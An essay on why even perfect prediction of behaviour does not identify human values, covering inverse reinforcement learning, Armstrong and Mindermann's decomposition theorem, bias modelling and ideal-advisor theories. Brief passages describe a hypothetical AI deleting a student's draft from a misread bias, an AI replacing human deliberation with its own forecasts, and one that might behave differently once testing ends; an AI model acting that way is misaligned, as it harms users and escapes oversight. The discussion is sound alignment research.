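Even if a person never makes mistakes, several reward functions fit their behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision.

Another kind, called potential shaping, moves reward from one step of a plan to another. Suppose a resident walks to a shop that is worth 10 to them. Crossing the old footbridge takes 1 unit of effort and using the road takes 3, so the totals are 9 and 7, and the resident takes the bridge. On a rival reading, the resident gains an extra 4 from setting out for the bridge and loses 4 when crossing it, which leaves the totals at 9 and 7. The council then diverts everyone who sets out for the bridge back to the road, which adds 1 unit of effort to the walk. On the first reading, setting out for the bridge is now worth 6, so the resident takes the road, which is still worth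 7. On the second reading, setting out for the bridge is worth 10, so the resident still does it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for the standard behavioural models, ambiguity about which reward function explains the behaviour does no harm if the system stays in the environment where it learned the reward function, but that good results aren't guaranteed in a new environment. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by imitation and failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. A robot trained with a method designed to separate the reward from the effects of the original environment developed a new crawling gait.

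More observation can reduce this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine a reward function up to a constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour in a single environment also doesn't determine the rewards for anything the person never does there. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the problem to several interacting people. An observer generally can't recover their complete rewards even from infinite data, and the paper proposes observing them in different environments. A full predictor would know what the resident would do after any diversion, so it could settle most of these questions, but only if it also knew how the resident's choices depend on rewards.

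### When the person may be irrational

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that last condition and assume that a system already knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly. The system can predict everything the person does, so further observation would teach it nothing. It still has to divide the policy into what the person wants and how they go about getting it.

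A reward function, *R*, represents what the person wants, and a planner, *p*, represents how they go about getting it, including all their reasoning, biases and habits. The planner is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) is a decomposition of the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

Their first theorem has two parts. First, for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = π. Second, for every planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. The first part holds because *p* can be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second part is true by definition.

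Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it has a serious consequence. Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. They connect this with David Hume's claim that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is. Here, the person's behaviour is what is, and their reward function determines what a machine that serves them ought to do.

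### Salad and cake

Suppose someone always eats salad in the morning and cake in the evening, and a helper who can predict this perfectly is deciding what to serve them. The table gives five decompositions of the person's policy. At each meal, the option they value has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0.

| Decomposition | What the person values | How they choose | What the helper should serve (morning, evening) |
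|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Salad in the morning, cake in the evening | They always pick what they value more | Salad, cake |
| Fully anti-rational | Cake in the morning, salad in the evening | They always pick what they value less | Cake, salad |
| Indifferent | Nothing | They would eat the same meals whatever they valued | Anything |
| Ordinary | Health, so salad at both meals | They follow their values in the morning and give in to cake in the evening | Salad, salad |
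| Ordinary, reversed | Cake at both meals | They go against their values in the morning and eat cake in the evening whatever they value | Cake, cake |

The first three rows are examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. They write the fully rational pair as (*p*g, *R*π). The reward function *R*π gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, and the "greedy" planner *p*g picks the act with the highest immediate reward. The fully anti-rational pair puts a minus sign in front of both parts, and the signs cancel. The indifferent pair combines a reward function that is 0 everywhere with the planner from the proof.

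All five decompositions predict the same meals, but between them they recommend every possible menu. Most people would choose the ordinary decomposition without hesitation, though its reverse isn't absurd. Many people would enjoy cake for breakfast and don't have it because they feel they shouldn't.

Forecasts about other situations helped with the diverted resident, but they don't help here. Suppose the helper also knows that the person would eat salad in the evening if guests were present. On the fully rational reading, the person values salad when guests are present, while on the ordinary reading, guests strengthen the person's resolve. Each reading can accommodate any further forecast, because the planner may treat every situation differently.

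Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the policy also covers what people do under manipulation. If adverts would make the person eat cake in the morning as well, the fully rational reading implies that they value morning cake once they have seen the adverts. A helper who accepted this reading would not object to showing the person the adverts. On the ordinary reading, the adverts make the person act against their values more often.

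### How costly a wrong choice can be

The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best possible result, as measured by a given reward function:

Reg(π, *R*) = (best possible total under *R*) − (total of π under *R*)

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that a helper who knows nothing about the reward function can't protect itself against high regret. For every policy π that the helper might follow,

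max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × (max over *R* and π′ of Reg(π′, *R*))

Under some possible reward function, the helper's policy is at least half as bad as the worst mistake anyone could make. This holds because the negative of every possible reward function is also possible. If the person values health, the best menu in the example scores 2 and the worst scores 0, so a menu that scores *x* has a regret of 2 − *x*. If they value the reverse, the same menu has a regret of *x*. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Serving one salad and one cake has a regret of 1 in both cases, and no other menu has a lower worst-case regret.

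The bound concerns only the worst case. If a helper gave the reversed reading a probability of one in a billion, serving two salads would be an excellent choice. But the helper would need a reason beyond the person's behaviour to consider that reading unlikely.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest decomposition doesn't work. They measure the simplicity of a decomposition by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

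Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for any decomposition into a program for the policy, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy itself. A short addition to a program for the policy is also enough to describe each of the degenerate pairs. For the fully rational pair, the addition is roughly "give 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, then pick the highest". The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any decomposition can be. A separate result is that every decomposition has about the same complexity as its reverse, since the two minus signs needed to reverse it take very little code.

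Rawat and Rust mention a similar construction in economics. An economist can set the reward for each act equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function always fits the person's behaviour perfectly, but it is generally wrong.

"About as simple" depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single character could stand for the ordinary decomposition, so the proofs assume a reasonable language in which operations such as negation have short programs. Small differences in length can still matter. If each extra bit halves a decomposition's probability, a reading that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. Even if reversing the ordinary reading took ten more bits, this need not favour the ordinary reading, because a programmer could just as easily start with someone who values cake and add minus signs to get the ordinary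 reading.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent pair takes hardly any longer to run than the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures, such as one in which the person is fully rational in half of all situations and indifferent in the other half.

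The paper also makes a stronger, unproven claim that any decomposition people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity counts against the reasonable decompositions. Even if the claim is false, a reasonable decomposition may tie with the degenerate ones, and a preference for simplicity still won't single it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with informal arguments, one of which is that a reasonable decomposition has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A decomposition that treats this effect as a bias has to specify its size for each product and each person.

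They also argue that this information isn't already in the policy, because people who observe the same behaviour disagree about what is rational. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of a puzzle about gambles, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. So a decomposition partly reflects the culture and history of whoever chose it. People have also tried for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality, without success.

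These arguments make the conjecture plausible but not certain. Because people disagree, no simple rule matches everyone's judgments, but one might still match them well enough for a helper to use. The claim is hard to test because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". According to the paper, such a definition would probably already solve the problem.

Christiano, whose easy goal inference problem also assumes perfect prediction, reached a similar conclusion without the theorems. Most error models add random noise to otherwise rational choices, but he argues that human decisions come from "a complicated mess of interacting process". He doubts that describing people's mistakes is any easier than describing all their behaviour. If researchers did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it would probably be something like reproductive success, which isn't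 what anyone wants a helper to promote. He accepts that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but probably not for designing a city.

### Assuming that people make particular mistakes

One reply is to build what psychologists already know about human error into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models biases such as discounting the future too steeply, and infers them together with people's preferences. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) assumes that a person plans a little, acts and then plans again, so its system can infer a goal even when the person fails to reach it.

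A known bias can even make someone's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so we can't infer their preference from their path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they want more.

A system that assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards may infer that they enjoy long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that they can write it again.

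Small errors in the behavioural model can also lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate prove this for slightly wrong assumptions about how much someone discounts the future or how their environment works. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors, although the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

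Even modelling the right bias may not be enough to identify a person's values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour fairly well. In its main example, a reward *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its value. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. After buying, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

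Someone with these preferences could behave in three ways. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises. A naïve person buys it and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never buys it. A model that assumes hyperbolic discounting must therefore also specify how people deal with their own changes of mind before it can predict behaviour from rewards.

Skalse and Abate then prove that an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts may still be unable to tell what that person would do without the bias. In an example with invented numbers, someone leaves an envelope unopened until tomorrow, which counts half as much to them as today. The envelope may contain a birthday card, worth 4 to them if opened today and 10 if opened tomorrow, or a bill, worth −6 if opened today and −10 if opened tomorrow. Waiting is better by one point either way (5 against 4, or −5 against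 −6), so even if their choices were partly random, they would wait equally often in both cases. A more patient version of this person, who counted tomorrow at 90 percent, would still wait to open the card (9 against 4) but would open the bill today (−6 against −9). The observer therefore can't tell from the waiting alone whether the person is being patient or procrastinating.

The theorem covers nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, but only one environment at a time. Watching the person open other envelopes might show which explanation is right. A full predictor could therefore do better if we also knew the person's exact bias, but that is difficult to find out.

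### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them, using simulated agents that moved around a grid of good and bad squares. An overconfident agent took the shortest path and ignored the risk of slipping onto bad squares, and a short-sighted one went to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A neural network learned how each agent planned, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the agent had.

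Without further assumptions, this method can't distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises its negative. The team therefore assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the agent was close to rational or that its rewards on some tasks were known.

The results were mixed. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned so inaccurately that its errors far outweighed this gain. Better networks may have changed that since 2019, but Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem implies that the assumptions are still necessary.

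People's rewards are sometimes easy to identify. Rawat and Rust cite a study that assumed professional tennis players get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on what players could believe, the researchers could then infer how players thought their choice of serve affected their chances of winning. The assumed rewards are sensible, but they come from knowing why people play professional tennis, and few parts of life have such obvious rewards.

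More recent work allows for mistakes of any kind, as long as someone sets an upper bound on their size. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines the behaviour of several imperfect people who share a reward function. Someone sets a limit for each person on how far their behaviour may fall short of the best possible, and the system keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Under certain conditions, this recovers the rewards that would justify ideal behaviour, even if nobody in the group behaves ideally.

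For the salad eater, the declared limit determines which readings remain possible. A limit of 0 allows the fully rational reading but excludes the ordinary one, because someone who values health loses a point every evening. A limit of 1 also allows the ordinary reading and its reverse, and a limit of 2 allows all the readings. Adding a second person who eats salad at both meals, with a limit of 0, would exclude the preference for cake at both meals. But someone has to know that the second person has the same values and never makes mistakes. A reward function that values everything equally fits in every case, and Kim and colleagues need extra rules to exclude such useless answers.

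Uncertain situations can also reveal more about a person's values than clear ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people choosing between two options without knowing all the facts, and infers how they weigh different kinds of error. Suppose an official closes bridges whenever the chance of a collapse is above 20 percent. If the official judges the chances correctly, they must consider a missed collapse four times as bad as a needless closure, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Bridges that are almost certain to stand or fall would reveal much less, because officials with very different priorities would treat them alike.

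The paper also gives conditions under which an observer can identify someone's exact preferences even if that person doesn't decide optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that such conditions must exclude some ways of making mistakes. As with the footbridge resident, misjudged risks can offset different priorities, so two officials with different priorities can close exactly the same bridges.

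### Relying on realistic priors

Beren Millidge is more optimistic in *Should We Be Behaviourist About AIs Values* (2025), a blog post that Millidge describes as very uncertain. Millidge disputes the argument that AI systems will almost certainly have bad values because only a tiny fraction of the infinitely many reward functions are good, comparing it to arguing that nobody can learn from evidence because infinitely many hypotheses fit it. Learners succeed because they penalise complexity, which eliminates most of the absurd hypotheses and lets them settle on sensible ones once they have enough data.

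This is a good reply when a system learns from examples labeled with correct rewards, which is close to the case Millidge discusses. A strange reward function that matches the examples but behaves differently elsewhere will usually be complicated. But the argument doesn't help separate values from mistakes. The degenerate readings of the salad eater are simple, and since they never make a wrong prediction, more data can't provide evidence against them. The rewards in the examples may also come from people who make mistakes. If raters give cake high marks in the evening, the simplest function that predicts their marks will reproduce this preference, whether or not it was a mistake.

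Millidge also suggests that neural networks may have priors about values that are close to human ones, because people write about values constantly and human values came from a similar learning process. Millidge expects some differences at the margins, just as some image-recognition networks rely on textures where people rely on objects and their boundaries. Millidge thinks researchers should test how closely the networks' priors match human ones.

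This second suggestion is more promising, because such a prior would be much more specific than a preference for short programs. Human writing makes a language model unlikely to conclude that a donor cares only about receipts, and in the same way it would probably lead the model to favour the ordinary reading of the salad eater over the anti-rational one.

Armstrong and Mindermann could accept all of this. They note that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A language model could learn these assumptions from human writing, along with people's disagreements about whether eating cake in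 the evening is a lapse.

### Taking people at their word

Asking the person whether the cake was a mistake doesn't show which decomposition in the table is right, although most people would consider the question settled if the person said the next morning, "I wish I hadn't eaten that." Speech is part of the policy, so a full predictor has already forecast the remark, and every decomposition can accommodate it. On the fully rational reading, the person values eating cake in the evening and expressing regret at breakfast, perhaps because it seems polite. On the indifferent reading, the remark is another habit. On the anti-rational reading, it works against the person's wishes, like everything else they do.

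To treat the remark as testimony, the helper has to assume that people usually recognise their own mistakes and report them honestly. Suppose the helper first considers the ordinary and fully rational readings equally likely. If it assumes that people express regret after 90 percent of their mistakes and after only 10 percent of choices that weren't mistakes, the remark makes the ordinary reading nine times as likely as the fully rational one. If it assumes the opposite percentages, the remark makes the fully rational reading nine times as likely. The helper can't learn the right percentages by comparing people's remarks with their mistakes unless it already knows which choices were mistakes.

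Trusting people's remarks is therefore a normative assumption too, but it is a modest one that people rely on every day. A helper that accepts it can learn from an enormous amount of conversation. It can also learn about biases that no psychologist has described, as long as people notice and complain about them.

However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that their reports of what they value can change with the order of the questions. A helper could reduce the effect of question order by asking in both orders, but this wouldn't reveal biases the person never notices.

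Honest remarks can also conflict. At breakfast, the salad eater regrets the cake, but in the evening they say that life is short and that they are far too strict with themselves in the mornings. If they say both things every day, the helper has to decide whether they judge their own life better in the morning or in the evening. It could predict both remarks word for word without knowing the answer.

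## What people would endorse on reflection

A helper that can't tell whether to believe the salad eater at breakfast or in the evening could predict what the person would say after a month of careful thought about both remarks. A full predictor could make that prediction too. The prediction may be more than extra evidence, because several philosophers hold that people's values are whatever they would endorse under the right conditions. If so, a system that correctly predicted what people would endorse under those conditions would have identified their values.

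### Why first answers are a poor target

People's immediate verdicts change with irrelevant details. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72 percent chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain programme.

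A predictor that knows the wording can forecast both results, but the two forecasts imply opposite answers about which programme people value more.

Training and a pause for thought don't seem to make moral judgments much less sensitive to wording and order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and the trolley problem, which is about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Wording and order affected the philosophers substantially, and at least as much as they affected other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think of other ways to describe the case did not reduce the effects. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, the order effects also held up after accounting for expertise and familiarity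 with the cases, and later studies confirmed them.

A pause in an experiment is far shorter than the reflection philosophers usually have in mind, so this doesn't show that a month of thought would fail. Mood may be easier to correct for. The salad eater, who is strict at breakfast and indulgent in the evening, might be neither after a few weeks of thought.

### Values as idealised responses

Lewis, who imagined an investigator working out Karl's beliefs and desires, also proposed in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999) that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. This leaves open what valuing is, what sorts of things we can value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. Lewis thought that to value something is to desire to desire it, so smokers who want a cigarette but wish they didn't want it don't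 value smoking. He thought conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible.

The theory reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, which a predictor might forecast. Lewis admitted that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed.

Full-information accounts use a similar idea to explain what is good for a particular person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, develops these accounts in steps. The simplest account is that whatever I desire is good for me, but I may desire a drug because I don't know its long-term effects. So perhaps something is good for me if I would desire it knowing the consequences. I would also need to know the alternatives, understand the information, have experienced the lives open to me, and reason well about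 how to get what I want.

Someone who met all these conditions might be very unlike me. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's fully informed counterpart has learned to enjoy proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to work on a hard mathematical problem is little evidence of what would be a good life for the labourer. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore suggested in 1986 that we should treat the informed counterpart as an ideal advisor and ask what the counterpart would want the actual person to want.

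In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar, called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a superintelligent machine. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a machine that would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would act only to the extent that most people would then want the same thing. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagree about pizza toppings.

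Yudkowsky explained the role of prediction in a comment on a forum post by Luke Muehlhauser and the user crazy88. A machine first builds an accurate model of how a person makes decisions. If the person thinks a glass of bleach is water, the model correctly predicts that they will drink it. The machine then replaces the person's beliefs in the model with its own better ones and runs the model again, which now predicts that the person would ask for water.

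This works only if the machine can separate the person's beliefs from what they ultimately value. Yudkowsky acknowledged that extracting coherent values from a messy model of a human would be hard. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem adds to the difficulty, because even a perfect model of someone's behaviour doesn't determine which parts of it are mistakes.

A full predictor could avoid the separation by forecasting what the person would do if someone told them, "That's bleach." It would not need to identify which part of the person's mind the warning had changed. A theory like Lewis's seems to offer the same shortcut for values in general. If people value what they would endorse under ideal conditions, the system only needs to forecast that endorsement, though someone must first specify which conditions are ideal.

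### Choosing the conditions

At the symposium where Lewis first presented his theory, Smith (1989) gave a different account of those conditions in *Dispositional Theories of Value*. He argued that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason. One candidate is a principle of limited altruism: if you can relieve someone's pain, doing so is to that extent desirable. Smith accepted that if no such principles are valid, all judgments that an act is right are strictly speaking false, unless we revise our idea of rightness.

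The two theories could lead to different conclusions about the old man who thought the shopkeeper should have beaten the hungry boy. Suppose he imagined the boy's hunger and the beating as vividly as anyone could, and still wanted to want thieves punished. On Lewis's theory, that would be evidence that he values punishment. On Smith's theory, if the altruism principle is valid, he is reasoning badly unless he gives the boy's pain some weight. A full predictor could forecast what he would say after either kind of reflection. Choosing between them would require knowing whether the principle is valid, and the philosophers disagree about that.

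Even people who agree that reflection should consist of hearing the facts and arguments have to choose an order for the arguments. Suppose the footbridge resident is undecided and will hear from both the engineer and the society for preserving old bridges. A positive score means the resident leans towards keeping the bridge, and a negative score means they lean towards closing it. Each talk moves the resident 4 points towards the speaker's side, or 2 if they already lean the other way.

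| Order of talks | After the first talk | After both talks | After hearing both again in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, then society | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Society, then engineer | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The resident hears the same arguments in both rows but reaches opposite conclusions, and hearing them again strengthens each conclusion. The numbers are invented, but people plausibly respond like this at times. Someone who has just accepted that towns should minimise injuries may take the society's talk for nostalgia, while the engineer's figures may seem irrelevant to someone who has just accepted that a town shouldn't put a price on its history.

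Better prediction can establish whether the resident is like this. If they are, correctly predicting every number in the table would still not show which row gives the resident's values.

Letting people choose the conditions for their own reflection may not settle what they would endorse. Yudkowsky's definition gives them this choice by requiring that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But the resident may have no opinion about the order of the talks, or may want to hear only from friends. We could ask what procedure they would choose after reflection, but that reflection would need a procedure too. Checking whether they approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help either, because whichever speaker came first, the resident could sincerely say that this speaker had helped them understand the issue.

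A more promising reply is to rely only on conclusions that people would reach under all reasonable conditions. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule of acting only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. No sensible order of talks would make the resident want the bridge to collapse with children on it, so a machine could safely conclude that the resident doesn't want this. The rule would probably settle many questions, including some of the most important ones, but not whether to close the bridge. It also needs a list of reasonable conditions. Most people would exclude a month alone with a gifted propagandist, even if its effects were easy to predict.

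Muehlhauser and crazy88 discuss a third possibility, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine would simulate many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and let some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. If half the versions of the resident had heard the engineer first and half the society, the vote on the bridge would be tied, though one side might give way in return for something else it wanted. The result would depend on which versions took part. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane.

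### Objections to full information

A more basic problem with ideal advisors is that they may be impossible. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person has to live some lives to be able to judge them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. A retired general, for example, can't find out what it is like to have been a monk since childhood. The advisor might therefore have to live every life in turn, forget each one before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the advisor might still misjudge it, and that the process might drive the advisor insane.

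He had two other objections. An informed person's outlook would keep changing, so each person would have many advisors, who might disagree. An advisor who had experienced near-perfection might also decide that the actual person would be better off dead, much as people might rather die than live with severe brain damage.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 think the parliament answers most of these objections. It gives conflicting advisors a way to reach a decision, and no member needs amnesia because each lives only one life. They concede that the last objection may still hold, and that no member would have enough experience to compare their own life with all the others.

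In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern rejects the assumption that the advisor must be infallible. No way of making moral judgments could meet that standard, and an advisor who may sometimes be wrong doesn't need to have lived every life. A commenter on the post adds that the theory doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, the two may be incomparable, just as there may be no answer to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

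Norlin's review (1995) describes two related objections that the philosopher Connie Rosati raised the same year. First, people may not care what their ideal advisor wants for them. The advisor needs empathy to understand how it hurts friends to have their faults pointed out, but a blunt person without empathy may be unmoved by such an advisor's wishes. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like them to. Second, Rosati doubted that an ideal advisor is a coherent idea. The advisor would have to fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" to compare them, and someone that adaptable might not have enough personality left to prefer either.

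Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations include their ideals about what kind of person to be. This helps with a blunt person who would like to be kinder, but not with one who is content to be blunt. Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisors who know everything. An advisor who knew only as much as the person was capable of knowing could avoid them.

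Shemmer adds that the advisor needs a standard for turning their own wishes into advice. Suppose the advisor, who is the actual person's informed counterpart, has gone through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The advisor may now want the actual person to convert, though this would be unreasonable from that person's point of view. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory is supposed to explain what is good for someone.

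The best of these replies make the advisor more like a real person, and so easier to predict. But they give the designer more to decide, including how much the advisor should know, which mistakes are tolerable and who sits in the parliament.

A comment on *Against utilitarianism* quotes an argument by the philosopher David Enoch against idealising people's responses at all. We make sure a watch's battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be right even with a flat battery. Similarly, if people's responses make things valuable, it is hard to see why calm and informed responses should count for more than any others.

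This is less of a problem if reflection only helps people discover values they already have. Muehlhauser and crazy88 see extrapolated volition in roughly this way, as a method for learning what someone values rather than a definition of their values. That position is easier to defend, since a method can be useful without being perfect. But then even a correct forecast of what someone would endorse is only evidence of what they value, and it could be misleading.

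### Values that depend on a choice

For some questions, there may not yet be an answer for reflection to discover. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that certain choices are hard because the options are "on a par", not because we are ignorant. Options are on a par when we can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Suppose the town can afford to restore the footbridge or open a music school, but not both, and neither plan seems better. If the plans were equal, adding a bench to the bridge plan would make it the better one. If the choice is just as hard with the bench, the plans weren't equal. No scoring system can represent this, because if two plans have the same score, any improvement to one puts it ahead. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, describes forcing a ranking on such options as a kind of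 value distortion. Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people.

Others think hard choices are cases of uncertainty, or of vagueness in words such as "better". Chang replies in *Human in the Loop!* that in those cases the options themselves give us no reason against tossing a coin, whereas tossing a coin is never an appropriate way to settle a hard choice. This argument is not decisive, because people may refuse to toss a coin over whether to have children because the decision is so important, even if they are only unsure which life would be better.

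Chang's proposal about commitment matters more for prediction. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang thinks that people facing a hard choice can either commit or drift. Someone choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry may commit to Harry, and committing to him makes him the best person for them to spend their life with. If they only drift into living with Harry, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

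A full predictor might predict with certainty that this person will commit to Harry next spring. On Chang's view, it would still be a mistake to say that Harry is already the best partner for them. If a matchmaking system acted on the prediction and the person merely went along with it, they might never make the commitment, and the value it was supposed to create would not exist either. More prediction would not help, because the person has to make the commitment themselves.

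A follower of Lewis could answer that the person is already disposed to commit to Harry, and that this disposition is part of what they value now. Whether this answer succeeds depends largely on whether people create values when they commit or reveal values they already had, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would decide this. Even if Chang is right, the argument covers only options that are on a par, so a machine could still conclude that someone would rather have water than bleach before they commit to either.

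### Why preferences are a poor stand-in

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people always weigh their values on a single scale, which is part of their case against aligning AI with preferences. They reject the view that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that expected utility theory is the standard of rationality for people and machines. On this view, an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

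The objection that preferences leave out people's reasons has practical consequences. Two residents may both prefer to keep the bridge, one out of loyalty to the grandparents who built it and the other because it shortens the walk to work. If the town proposed to replace it with a new bridge on the same spot, the commuter would probably be satisfied, but the grandchild might be insulted. A ranking of outcomes omits these reasons, along with the descriptive content of words such as "loyal" and "disrespectful", which both describe and evaluate.

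They also argue that a rational person need not follow expected utility theory, and that the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. Someone who consistently prefers that other people suffer can satisfy it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form their preferences partly through interaction, and that these preferences differ in how abstract and how long-term they are. This makes it unclear which preferences a system should treat as authoritative.

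The missing reasons behind people's comparisons are a serious problem for reward models that learn only from those comparisons. They are less of a problem for a full predictor, which could forecast what both residents would say about the new bridge and the reasons they would give. The argument about acceptable preferences applies to reward models and full predictors alike, because perfectly forecasting a cruel preference is no reason to satisfy it.

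Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. As with commitment, predicting that people would agree may not be a substitute for their agreement. A landlord's correct prediction that a tenant would sign a lease doesn't bind the tenant to it. In a real negotiation, the people affected actually accept the result, but that result can still depend on who speaks first, so negotiation doesn't solve the problem of the two talks.

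### Whether people have to be asked

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who study how people and AI can supervise AI systems together, give people a special role for another reason. They describe humans as "definitionally the source of information about human values". By this they mean that something is a human value only if people hold it, and that an AI system's action can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They don't trust quick answers, so they suggest, for example, that carefully chosen people could deliberate about a series of questions, and an AI system would use their deliberations to draft a constitution for itself. The people would criticise the draft, and the system could point out inconsistencies in their criticisms.

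A reader called Charlie objected that a committee is a physical system, so a good enough AI system could predict it. Before an important decision, the system could forecast how the committee would respond to its proposal and use the forecast as feedback. If the forecast was accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Charlie also doubted that better conditions would make people's answers "accurate", because their conclusions can depend on what they happen to have read, and some people may consider their snap judgments an important part of being human.

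Bridgers replied for the team by asking how anyone would know the forecasts were accurate. Real people would have to check them at first, and keep checking as values changed. The system might also behave differently once the tests were over.

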